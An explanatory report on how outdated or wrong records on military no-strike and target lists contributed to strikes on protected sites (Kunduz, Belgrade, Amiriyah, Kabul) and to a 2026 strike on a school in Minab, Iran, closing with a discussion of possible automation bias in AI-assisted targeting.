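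France takes a similar view of how much weight to give an estimate. Its joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls its method "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise hold that the method should not be the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and both forces leave the decision to the commander.

### Four ways the list can fail

Some protected places never get onto the list. Analysts look first for sites near existing targets. Where a command has no target list or defined search area, they work by city size, starting with the capital and ending with towns of under 20,000 people, so a village clinic that opened last year may wait a long time to be listed. A command can add an unverified place to protect it while analysts check the details, but someone has to report it first. It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was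 on a no-strike list. Kumar wants investigators to establish whether it was and, if so, why nobody consulted the list before the strike.

An entry can also have an old or wrong location. If a clinic moves across town, the list may still protect the empty building while the new clinic has no entry. The DIA looks for one crude version of this error, in which an analyst has plotted a place at the centre of its city. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 also involved a wrong location. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow commands to limit later reviews to additions and deletions, on the grounds that someone has already verified the original entries. This saves work, but an entry that was right five years ago may never be checked again.

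A check can also miss a protected building that two datasets describe differently. Suppose the target database lists a "naval barracks" under one identification number and a civilian dataset lists the same building as a "girls' primary school" under another. Comparing names or numbers will find no match. Comparing locations might, but only if both entries have good coordinates or outlines and the check includes both datasets. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note that the site was a school was reportedly in a tool with no link to the official database.

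Even a match between the no-strike list and a target list may not alarm staff, because some overlaps are legitimate. US procedure deliberately keeps two function codes for a place that has lost its protection, and a protected building inside a base can share the base's identification number. Staff who are used to such overlaps need a way to tell an authorised double entry from a contradiction.

Finally, a correct list can fail to reach the people firing. Commands distribute it mainly through MIDB, and allies and units without access rely on copies emailed or posted online. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that delays in passing on changes increase the risk of unintended harm.

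### The attack on the Kunduz hospital

In autumn 2015 the Taliban overran Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan. Early on 3 October, while US special forces were helping Afghan troops retake the city, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The hospital was on the US no-strike list. The attack killed 42 people, according to Gawker.

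The first failure came during planning. The Washington Times (2016) reports from the US investigation that special forces staff wrote the plan for retaking the city without the no-strike list, although they could have downloaded it from several sources. They then loaded the incomplete plan onto the aircraft's computers. An officer in the operations centre remembered seeing the hospital's coordinates on a piece of paper at least two days before the attack. The investigators concluded that the list was "available but not considered".

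The crew took off 69 minutes earlier than planned and had no time to load more data. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, confirmed that they did not have the no-strike list on board, according to the Portland Press Herald. Early in the flight, someone fired a surface-to-air missile at the aircraft, and the crew moved away, which made their targeting system less accurate. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters in November 2015 that the coordinates for the intended target, a Taliban-held building, then led the crew to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received and settled on the hospital.

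Nobody was shooting from the hospital, and the intended target was about 400 metres away, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016). About a minute before firing, Campbell said, the crew sent their headquarters the hospital's coordinates as the target location. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

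MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes into the attack. Their message passed through several levels of command, and it was not clear at first who was firing. According to the investigators' account quoted by KPBS (2016), the special forces commander on the ground halted the attack at about 2:38, so the gunship kept firing for about 19 minutes after the first warning. MSF says the attack lasted more than an hour, twice as long as the investigators found.

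Formal collateral damage estimation might not have helped. The 2015 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules for it, issued two months after the attack, exempts aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, the largest calibre on an AC-130. The most useful check would have been to compare the crew's coordinates with the no-strike list, which software can do in seconds. Votel said that the military now requires crews to have no-strike data loaded before they fly. This addresses the lack of data on the aircraft, but the onboard copy can go out of date, and a headquarters still has to compare the coordinates it receives with the list.

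### Do notifications from aid organisations work?

Aid organisations can tell the warring parties where they work, a practice called humanitarian notification or deconfliction. In several wars the United Nations has collected these details and passed them on. Some notifications cover fixed sites, such as hospitals, and others cover a convoy's route and timing. The law protects civilian sites even without a notification, so the purpose of notifying is to prevent mistakes.

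For a new entry on its no-strike list, the US military wants the date, the name, precise coordinates, the outline of the building and, if known, the number of people there and their working hours. It also encourages those who report sites to say how long they expect to stay. Outside organisations generally can't edit MIDB, so a coordinator has to enter the information for them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect some of it to arrive by phone, fax, e-mail or personal visit. At each transfer, someone may mistype a coordinate or leave a message unread. If an organisation moves without reporting it, the old entry stays.

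A correct entry and urgent phone calls may not be enough to protect a site, as the attack in Kunduz showed. In north-west Syria, attacks damaged several sites whose coordinates had been shared through the United Nations. A UN board of inquiry found in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out some of the attacks. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, although the charity had coordinated the convoy's movements with the Israeli military. The military blamed misidentification and breaches of its procedures, and dismissed two officers.

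These cases suggest that organisations should not treat an acknowledgement from a headquarters as proof that pilots and drone crews have the information. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because an attack that a notification prevented usually leaves no public trace. Notification can correct an honest mistake, but it offers little protection from an attacker who wants to hit hospitals, and may even help that attacker find them.

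### Would publishing the lists help an enemy hide?

Militaries reasonably object to publishing their no-strike lists. An enemy who knew exactly which buildings were off limits could move fighters or weapons into them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that insurgents may exploit hospitals, food distribution points and refugee camps in this way. A full list could also show which areas US analysts had studied closely and which they had neglected.

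The usual reply is that an enemy already knows that hospitals and schools are protected, and can find most of them on an ordinary map. Hiding in a listed building also does not guarantee safety, because misuse can end its protection. These points weaken the objection, but attacking a misused hospital still takes more time and evidence, and an enemy can benefit from the delay.

Secrecy is a much weaker reason for refusing to tell an organisation what the list records about its own sites. If a charity supplies the coordinates of its clinic, a military reveals very little by confirming privately that it has entered them correctly. The charity could then report a wrong location or a recent move before anyone relied on the entry.

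## Which earlier strikes rested on old or wrong information?

An outdated database entry for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a protected place, contributed to its bombing on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. An American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people. According to the US government, the crew hit the building they were ordered to hit, but planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office.

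American aircraft also bombed a shelter full of civilians in Baghdad in 1991, and they bombed Red Cross warehouses in Kabul twice in October 2001. The role of old data differed between the two cases, and it may not have contributed to the Baghdad bombing at all.

### How the CIA chose the wrong building in Belgrade

CIA director George Tenet (1999) explained the error to a House of Representatives committee that July in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a state agency that traded in defence equipment. CIA officers had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of the maps showed the directorate or the embassy's current location.

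An intelligence officer therefore estimated the directorate's position. Thomas Pickering, a senior US diplomat, described the method to the Chinese government in June 1999 (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*). The officer marked two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party headquarters, whose addresses were known, about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from them to that street and carried the street numbers across. This works only if parallel streets share a numbering sequence and have their odd and even numbers on the same sides. Several of the method's assumptions were wrong in this part of Belgrade, and it led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

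The US Army teaches this technique for finding a rough position in the field, but Tenet said that nobody should use it for aerial targeting. The coordinates were wrong from the start, not out of date. They were only about three weeks old when the bombs fell.

### Why the databases did not expose the mistake

The second failure did involve old data. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the CIA (1999) told its staff a week after the bombing that the databases of the DIA, the national mapping agency and US European Command still lacked its new location when the bombing took place. Every database that listed the embassy gave its old address, about four miles from the new one.

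American diplomats had visited the Chinese embassy's new building in Belgrade, and according to Pickering its address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. A 1997 US intelligence report on another subject also mentioned the correct address, but nobody copied it into the databases. Much the same thing reportedly happened to the analyst's 2019 note about the school at Minab.

Tenet gave two reasons for the neglect. The databases existed to catalogue targets, so analysts paid little attention to embassies. Database work was also unrewarding, and managers often cut it first when resources were tight. At the hearing, Representative Nancy Pelosi said one agency had told the committee that Yugoslavia itself was a low intelligence priority. Tenet "vehemently" disagreed, but later conceded that the databases might not have been given the same high priority as the region.

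The checks then failed one after another. The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The file contained no warning that the position was an estimate. Reviewers at European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping agency analyst had entered in the database. Tenet called this circular, because the database entry repeated the location the reviewers were supposed to be testing.

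Staff also checked whether any protected places were nearby. The check should have caught the error because a current entry for the embassy would have matched the target's coordinates. But the list of protected places was not independent of the other databases, so it contained the same old address. Analysts saw no flags or other markings on satellite images and concluded that the attack posed no risk to diplomatic buildings.

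More senior reviewers didn't catch the location error that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defence, said that those who approved targets asked whether a target was legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and how to limit the damage. He said they normally assumed that someone else had located it correctly. Hamre thought that senior officers would have questioned the location if the file had described how it was determined.

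Time pressure probably made this worse. Hamre told the committee that the military was looking for more targets because the campaign had lasted longer than expected. The CIA did not normally assemble complete target files by itself, and Tenet said it had no written procedures for doing so.

### One officer's doubts

A CIA officer who did not work on targeting nearly exposed the mistake. He heard about the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information, a few years earlier, that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May, according to Tenet, he phoned an officer at the American task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not yet know that the directorate was on the target list.

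He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that aircraft were due to bomb the building that night. He couldn't reach his first contact, and by the time he got through to another officer in Naples, the bomber was on its way. Officers there later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Nobody told the senior managers who might have stopped the attack.

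A *New York Times* investigation in April 2000 found that the warnings had begun earlier than Tenet's account suggested, according to a summary by FAIR, an American media-watch group. Eight days before the strike, the officer told an official at the mapping agency that the directorate was somewhere else. The official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between the officer and the analyst who had chosen the building. A few days later the agency gave the officer six more images, which convinced him that the building was not the directorate.

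Headquarters staff had the authority to halt a strike, and Hamre told the committee that they had used it several times during the campaign. In this case, the doubt reached them as a question about the building's label. It would have helped to make someone responsible for resolving that question before the bomber took off. But as Representative Julian Dixon pointed out at the hearing, even if this officer had stopped the strike at the last minute, that would not have shown that the system worked, because he had come across the target almost by accident. Tenet later commended him for his efforts, according to The Independent.

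### What changed after Belgrade

The DIA and the mapping agency set up a rapid procedure for critical database updates, and the government told its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. Pickering also promised that the United States would ask other governments and interested organisations where their buildings were. Douglas Waller reported in *Time* that US officials had already begun doing this after the bombing in May, by phoning foreign missions in Washington to ask for their Belgrade addresses. They could have asked for the same information in March.

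Hamre suggested that each target file should describe how analysts had located the target, with higher standards for office buildings in cities than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries. Tenet wanted people who knew a city first-hand to review and approve proposed targets there. Hamre supported the idea but doubted it would work in a big war, noting that the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War. He was more confident that such people could help compile the no-strike list, which they could do before the fighting started.

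Tenet also wanted data to enter the databases automatically, but twenty years later the DIA was still entering it by hand. Most of the other remedies dealt with embassies or location errors. They would have done less to prevent the kind of error reported at Minab, in which an ordinary building's coordinates are correct but its occupant has changed.

### Did the United States bomb the embassy on purpose?

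China has never accepted that the bombing of its Belgrade embassy was a mistake. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five objections. The ministry argued that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that it knew the layout of foreign missions in the city. It said that using a soldier's field technique to plan an air strike made no sense, and that US databases are updated frequently and distinguish targets from protected places. It also found it inconceivable that the whole review process had missed the errors. China still agreed to accept $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for damage to its property.

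The first two objections are largely correct, but they don't refute the American account. Many US officials did know where the embassy was, as Tenet admitted, but that doesn't show that their knowledge had reached the targeting databases. China's fourth objection addresses this point, but it assumes the databases were maintained to a standard that both Tenet and Hamre said they did not meet.

In October 1999 two newspapers, Britain's *Observer* and Denmark's *Politiken*, reported that NATO had bombed the Chinese embassy deliberately. Their unnamed NATO sources said the embassy was rebroadcasting Yugoslav army communications and that NATO had removed it from a list of prohibited targets, according to the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*. One source, who had monitored Yugoslav broadcasts, said the signals disappeared for 24 hours after NATO bombed the Yugoslav president's residence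 on 23 April. Britain immediately denied the report, according to The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*, and the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, called it "balderdash".

Jens Holsøe, who worked on the story for *Politiken*, became suspicious because Tenet had said that satellite images showed no flags, seals or clear markings. At street level the building had a bronze plaque and a large red flag. This does not show that Tenet lied, because the plaque would not be visible in a satellite image and a flag on a pole can be hard to see from above. But a visitor could easily have identified the building. The images may also have been more revealing than Tenet suggested. A senior intelligence official told the *New York Times* that any imagery expert should have seen that the building did not look like a warehouse or a Serbian government building.

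The same *Times* investigation, for which Steven Lee Myers interviewed more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe, found no evidence of a deliberate attack. In Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000), the military analyst William Arkin also concluded that the CIA had simply picked the wrong building from a map. FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American air staff, although the claim of a deliberate attack came from European officers, and that the *Times* identified none of its unnamed sources as European. Both objections are reasonable. But Myers said in CJR's *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024) that no other journalist had since matched the *Observer*'s central claims. Holsøe and his British colleague John Sweeney still stood by those claims in 2019.

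The two accounts disagree about whether the embassy's correct location was ever on the prohibited list. According to the *Observer*'s sources, it was there until someone removed it, while Tenet said it was never there. The list itself could settle this, but neither side has published it. An error is still the better-supported explanation, because it rests on a detailed chronology that embarrassed the agencies that supplied it, while the claim of a deliberate strike relies on anonymous sources and no published document. However, most of the evidence for an error comes from the US government, which carried out the strike.

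### The Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad

Before dawn on 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, two American F-117 aircraft bombed a reinforced concrete building in Amiriyah, a residential district of Baghdad. The bombs killed more than 400 civilians sheltering inside. US planners called the building the Al Firdos bunker and had listed it as a military command post.

Iraq had built the Amiriyah building in Baghdad as an air-raid shelter during its war with Iran in the 1980s, and the Pentagon knew this. In its 1992 report to Congress on the conduct of the Gulf War, the Pentagon said that Iraq had later converted the shelter into a command centre, citing camouflage, barbed wire and guards. It also said that planners had not known civilians were inside. But former Baghdad residents told Middle East Watch, then a division of Human Rights Watch, that the building was plainly marked as a public shelter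 and that large numbers of civilians had used it throughout the air war. Middle East Watch reported their accounts in *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991) and criticised the United States for giving no warning that it no longer regarded the building as a shelter.

Analysts had replaced an older description, "civilian shelter", with a newer one, "command post", so it is hard to call the record stale. The older description turned out to matter more for the people inside. Both may have been true, if Iraqi officials were using part of the building while families slept in another. A rule that staff always prefer the latest entry would not have helped.

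The planners did not know enough about who went in and out. Daytime images of military vehicles outside a bunker do not show who sleeps there. Recent observation in the evening and early morning, when residents would have been arriving and leaving, was the check most likely to have caught the problem. Planners had good reason to look, because people who had used the building as a shelter in one war could be expected to return to it in the next.

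After the attack, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, began to review proposed targets in Baghdad personally, and strikes on the city fell sharply. Fewer strikes meant fewer chances to repeat the mistake, but did not by themselves improve the intelligence behind each target.

### The Red Cross warehouses in Kabul

On 16 October 2001, in the second week of the American air campaign in Afghanistan, US Navy aircraft bombed an ICRC warehouse compound in Kabul and wounded a guard. The Pentagon said it had seen military vehicles in the area, had believed the Taliban stored military equipment in the warehouses, and had not known the ICRC was using them. The ICRC said each building had a large red cross on its roof, visible from the air.

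After the strike, the ICRC again gave US authorities the location of its facilities. On 26 October, American aircraft bombed the same compound a second time and destroyed food and blankets meant for about 55,000 people. The Pentagon provisionally attributed the second attack to human error in the targeting process.

The first strike may have relied on an outdated record, for example if the Taliban had used the warehouses earlier. It may equally have resulted from a misreading of vehicles that were only parked nearby. The Pentagon's statement gave no date for the intelligence about stored equipment, so the strike can't be confidently attributed to outdated information.

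The second strike is clearer, because by then the US government knew who was using the compound, both from its own mistake and from the ICRC. That correction was at most ten days old, but it didn't stop the attack. Checking the day's targets against an updated no-strike list should have prevented it. After Belgrade, American officials had promised to ask outside organisations where their buildings were. In Kabul the ICRC supplied that information and was bombed again, so collecting better data was only part of the remedy. The crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015 also lacked information that other parts of the military already had.

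| | Belgrade, 1999 | Amiriyah, 1991 | Kabul, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contents of the record** | Supply office at the embassy's coordinates; embassy at its former address | Military command post in a former air-raid shelter | Taliban military storage |
| **Age of the information** | Target location about three weeks; embassy address about three years out of date | Newer than the building's entry as a shelter; exact date not public | Not public for the first strike; overtaken by a correction before the second |
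| **Newer or better information, and who held it** | Current address, known to US diplomats and printed in the phone book | Civilians' use of the shelter, known to local residents | ICRC's use of the compound, known to the ICRC and, by the second strike, to the US government |
| **Check that should have caught the error** | Comparison with an accurate no-strike list | Observation of who entered and left at night | Comparison with an updated no-strike list |
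| **What changed afterwards** | Faster database updates and mandatory reports of embassy moves | Schwarzkopf's personal review of targets in Baghdad | ICRC repeated its locations after the first strike; Pentagon investigated the second |
| **Main kind of error** | Wrong location, missed because of old data | Incomplete knowledge of who was inside | Unclear for the first strike; unused correction for the second |

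### How common are such errors?

These cases became famous because of who was inside the buildings, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. There is a rough count for the 1999 campaign. Hamre told Congress that NATO had attacked more than 900 targets and caused unintended damage on 30 occasions. In ten of these, the weapons damaged the intended target but also killed civilians, as when a passenger train raced onto a bridge just before a bomb hit it. In three, people identified the wrong target, and in two, equipment failed. Investigators had not yet determined whether human or mechanical error caused another 14. The last was the embassy strike, which Hamre called the only case in which staff had misidentified a target while developing it.

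With one such error in 900 targets, Hamre said that the system had worked for 99.9 per cent of them. That figure is probably too high. When an embassy is bombed, its government will announce the mistake within hours. If NATO had bombed an empty office in the belief that it belonged to the Yugoslav army, NATO might never have learned of the mistake.

Later evidence suggests that militaries undercount these mistakes. In December 2021 the *New York Times* published more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties, most of them from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In the cases where the military admitted civilian casualties, it attributed only 4 per cent to misidentification. At the places its reporters visited, the *Times* found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the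 civilian deaths and injuries.

The two percentages describe different sets of strikes, so the gap between them does not measure the military's error exactly. But there is good reason to expect some error. The military's reviewers relied mainly on their own footage and records and rarely spoke to survivors, so records that had misled the planners could mislead the reviewers too, much as the circular check did before the bombing in Belgrade. The *Times* figures also imply that incidents involving misidentification harmed, on average, more than twice as many civilians as other incidents. This is to be expected, since casualty estimates tend to leave out the people inside a building wrongly listed as military.

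Larry Lewis, a researcher who has led studies of civilian casualties for the US military, puts the share higher still, attributing about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan to misidentification. His estimate covers a different kind of war. In many of these incidents, soldiers or aircrews saw someone digging beside a road or carrying something, and mistook a farmer for a fighter planting a bomb.

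In cases like these, the information is often only seconds old. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after surveillance crews had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours. The crews had plenty of current information but misread it. An updated database would not have prevented the strike, so Lewis's estimate is not a measure of how many civilians die because of outdated records.

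The best published clue about old information comes from *The Uncounted* (2017), for which Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, and in around half of those strikes they could find no Islamic State target nearby. They concluded that many civilian deaths resulted from flawed or outdated intelligence. They could have missed some targets, because fighters who were in a house on the day of a strike may leave no trace for a reporter who arrives months later. They also didn't separate flawed intelligence from outdated intelligence, so it is unclear how many of the errors a fresh check would have prevented.

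Old information therefore probably explains a small share of the incidents in which US forces harm civilians, because so many begin with someone misreading a live observation. Its share is likely larger among planned attacks on buildings, where staffs depend more on files and a single error can kill many people. Nobody has published a reliable figure for either group. To calculate one, researchers would need to know when someone last confirmed each building's use, and these studies do not sort their cases by that date.

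## How did a school in Minab come to be struck?

The Pentagon has investigated the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab but has not published its findings. Satellite images and videos show what happened to the building, but most of what the public knows about why it was on a target list comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so that explanation is less certain.

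### A headquarters becomes a school

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. A missile brigade of the IRGC's navy used the base, according to Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*, which draws on more than 30 satellite images. An image from 20 October 2013 shows a single walled compound with raised guard posts and a controlled entrance. By 28 October 2016, new walls separated two buildings in the north-east corner from the rest of the compound. That corner had three gates of its own, and two guard posts were gone.

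The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the new entrances to some time between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The New York Times (2026) also studied the imagery and found a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, describes an image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, that shows dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

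The images don't show when lessons began, and neither Amnesty nor the *Times* could establish the date. They also don't show exactly what the building was before it became a school. Shiva Amelirad, who represents Iranian teachers' unions abroad, told Amnesty that it had been the compound's command headquarters. If that is right, American analysts had good reason to list it as a target at the time.

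Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the school was "located on an active IRGC cruise missile base". However, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report in *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* that archived pages of the school's website show it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Both descriptions roughly fit the images, because the school stood inside the compound's old outer wall but had walls of its own.

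According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families in Minab, where most people belong to the Baluch minority. Neither the school's location nor the parents' jobs made the building military again.

### The morning of 28 February

The evidence for the order of events varies in quality. Amnesty International had a satellite image from that morning. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in wars, collected witness accounts, mostly from Iranian media.

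| Local time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 9:45 | US and Israeli strikes on Iran begin | US officials |
| About 10:00 | School staff start phoning parents | Accounts relayed from Minab by a resident |
| 10:15 | Iranian state media announce the closure of all schools | Public announcement |
| 10:23 | School and base show no damage | Satellite image |
| 10:45 | Missiles hit the school, on the official Iranian timing | Governor of Hormozgan province |
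| 11:16 to 11:20 | Missiles hit the school, on other accounts | Injured teacher; Iranian news report |
| 11:49 | A video of smoke over the base appears online | Video |

The strike more likely happened at the later time. A father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. The first reports on social media also appeared shortly after 11:30, which would be a long delay if the strike had happened at 10:45.

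Most witnesses describe two missiles. The injured teacher said they came less than a minute apart. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

The attackers almost certainly aimed at the school building rather than hitting it with a stray missile. Amnesty International found that the nearest other structure hit was about 74 metres away, and that the school's roof had collapsed in a way typical of a strike from above. At least 12 structures on the base also showed damage by 4 March. Several people told The Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list.

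There is strong evidence that an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the base, but only indirect evidence that one hit the school. A video released by Iran's Mehr News Agency shows a Tomahawk hitting the base, with smoke already rising from the direction of the school. Iranian state television displayed Tomahawk fragments in front of the ruined school, but Cohen and colleagues could not confirm where they had fallen. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that the US Navy had fired them in southern Iran that day.

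### How many people died?

Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, and Iranian officials later gave figures of 175 or more. In April the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the final count to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child of six months. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the 156.

Airwars now puts the minimum death toll at 157, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Its upper estimate is 168, according to the Associated Press. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead.

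The most credible death toll is about 156 or 157. The prosecutor is an Iranian official, but the revision contradicted the government's publicity, which kept using the higher number. Iran's football team wore badges reading "168" when it arrived at the World Cup. Many bodies were so badly damaged that families or laboratories had to identify them from clothing or DNA, which would also explain the early confusion.

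### Why the record stayed wrong

People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times in March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA data. The agency's "target coding" labelled the school building as a military target. The investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA had newer data.

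Accounts differ on how the building was labelled. One person told *The Washington Post* that it was listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but could not say whether staff had confused it with the school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, the United States had classified the building as a naval facility.

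An outdated record fits the evidence better than staff confusing the school with a depot. The preliminary finding and most later accounts describe outdated data, and the 2013 image confirms that the building had been part of the base. Confusion with a depot would make Minab a case of mistaken identity, closer to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

It is also unclear who should have corrected the entry. A person familiar with the process told the *Post* that responsibility probably lay with either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and countries such as China and North Korea.

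Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used for the school was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the dividing walls, gates and painted playground were already visible from above. If the figure is right, the imagery's age can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody studied the building in the imagery, or someone did and failed to recognise it as a school.

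An analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in the unconnected tool, and the information never reached commanders. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this information did not spread widely enough across agencies and staffs, and that the people who developed the target did not know about it.

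These reports support each other, although both rely on unnamed sources. The *Associated Press* reports that the analyst identified a school, while The Decoder mentions only changes at the site, so it is unclear how explicit the note was. The wording matters because a later search for "school" would find a note containing that word but could easily miss a comment about new walls.

If the two systems had been connected, target developers could have seen the note, but someone would still have had to read it and get the official entry changed. Staff could also have found the school before the war without any classified tool. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, whose sources thought an internet search could have prevented the strike.

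### The warnings and the opening attack

The most serious allegation is that commanders knew their records were old. According to the news site Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The officers put the targets on the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists for the start of the war.

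Cohen later reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the warnings were in "critical databases", and again cited the sources' view that ignoring them contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed this. The reports also don't establish whether any message mentioned the Minab building, or whether the warnings covered large parts of the list in general terms.

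A warning that some records are bad is easier for a commander to dismiss than one that identifies them. But it still changes the explanation for the strike. The 2019 note suggests that the correct information stayed in the wrong system. If CNN's sources are right, a warning did get through and senior officers decided that checking would take too long, a problem that better databases alone would not fix.

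US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Both militaries had prepared long target lists, and staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. The Washington Post could not establish whether the school was one of those additions. Three people familiar with US target vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation.

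Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

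Planners had a military reason to attack the Guard's navy early, because President Trump wanted to stop it from disrupting shipping in the region. This made the base an urgent target, but it doesn't explain why planners had to include every building in the old compound, or why nobody compared the school's entry with a recent image.

The *Post* reported that many of the locations on the two countries' lists came from Israeli intelligence. Israel says it had no role in the strike, and two Israeli officials said US forces had not cross-checked this target with them. It is unclear whether any Israeli information contributed to the US entry.

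### Did AI contribute to the mistake?

US forces planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which incorporated Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts describe the campaign as a whole and don't establish what the software did with the school's record.

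In March, officials mostly blamed people. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, and officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who had compiled the target lists and missed the changes in the imagery. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard's base was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. A former senior defence official told the *Post* that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a target list.

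If human analysts were the only cause, the same strike could have happened in a war without AI. The remedy would be to maintain the database properly and give analysts time to check it. Albergotti thinks more AI might even help, describing the mistake as one that AI would have been unlikely to make.

AI has a larger role in later accounts of the unpublished military review. Kalinin's *Удар США по школе в Иране* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's investigation, lists excessive trust in Maven among the causes, along with faulty intelligence and outdated satellite images. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, October 2026) also cites Bloomberg for the claim that the review attributes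 the strike to overreliance on AI.

This would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, without adequate checking. The old record would still be a human failure, but staff who believed that Maven checked for bad records could take the lack of an alert as evidence that a record was sound. If Maven did not run that check, the lack of an alert was no evidence about the building. Under this version, a military that speeds up its planning with AI also has to tell its staff exactly which checks the software performs.

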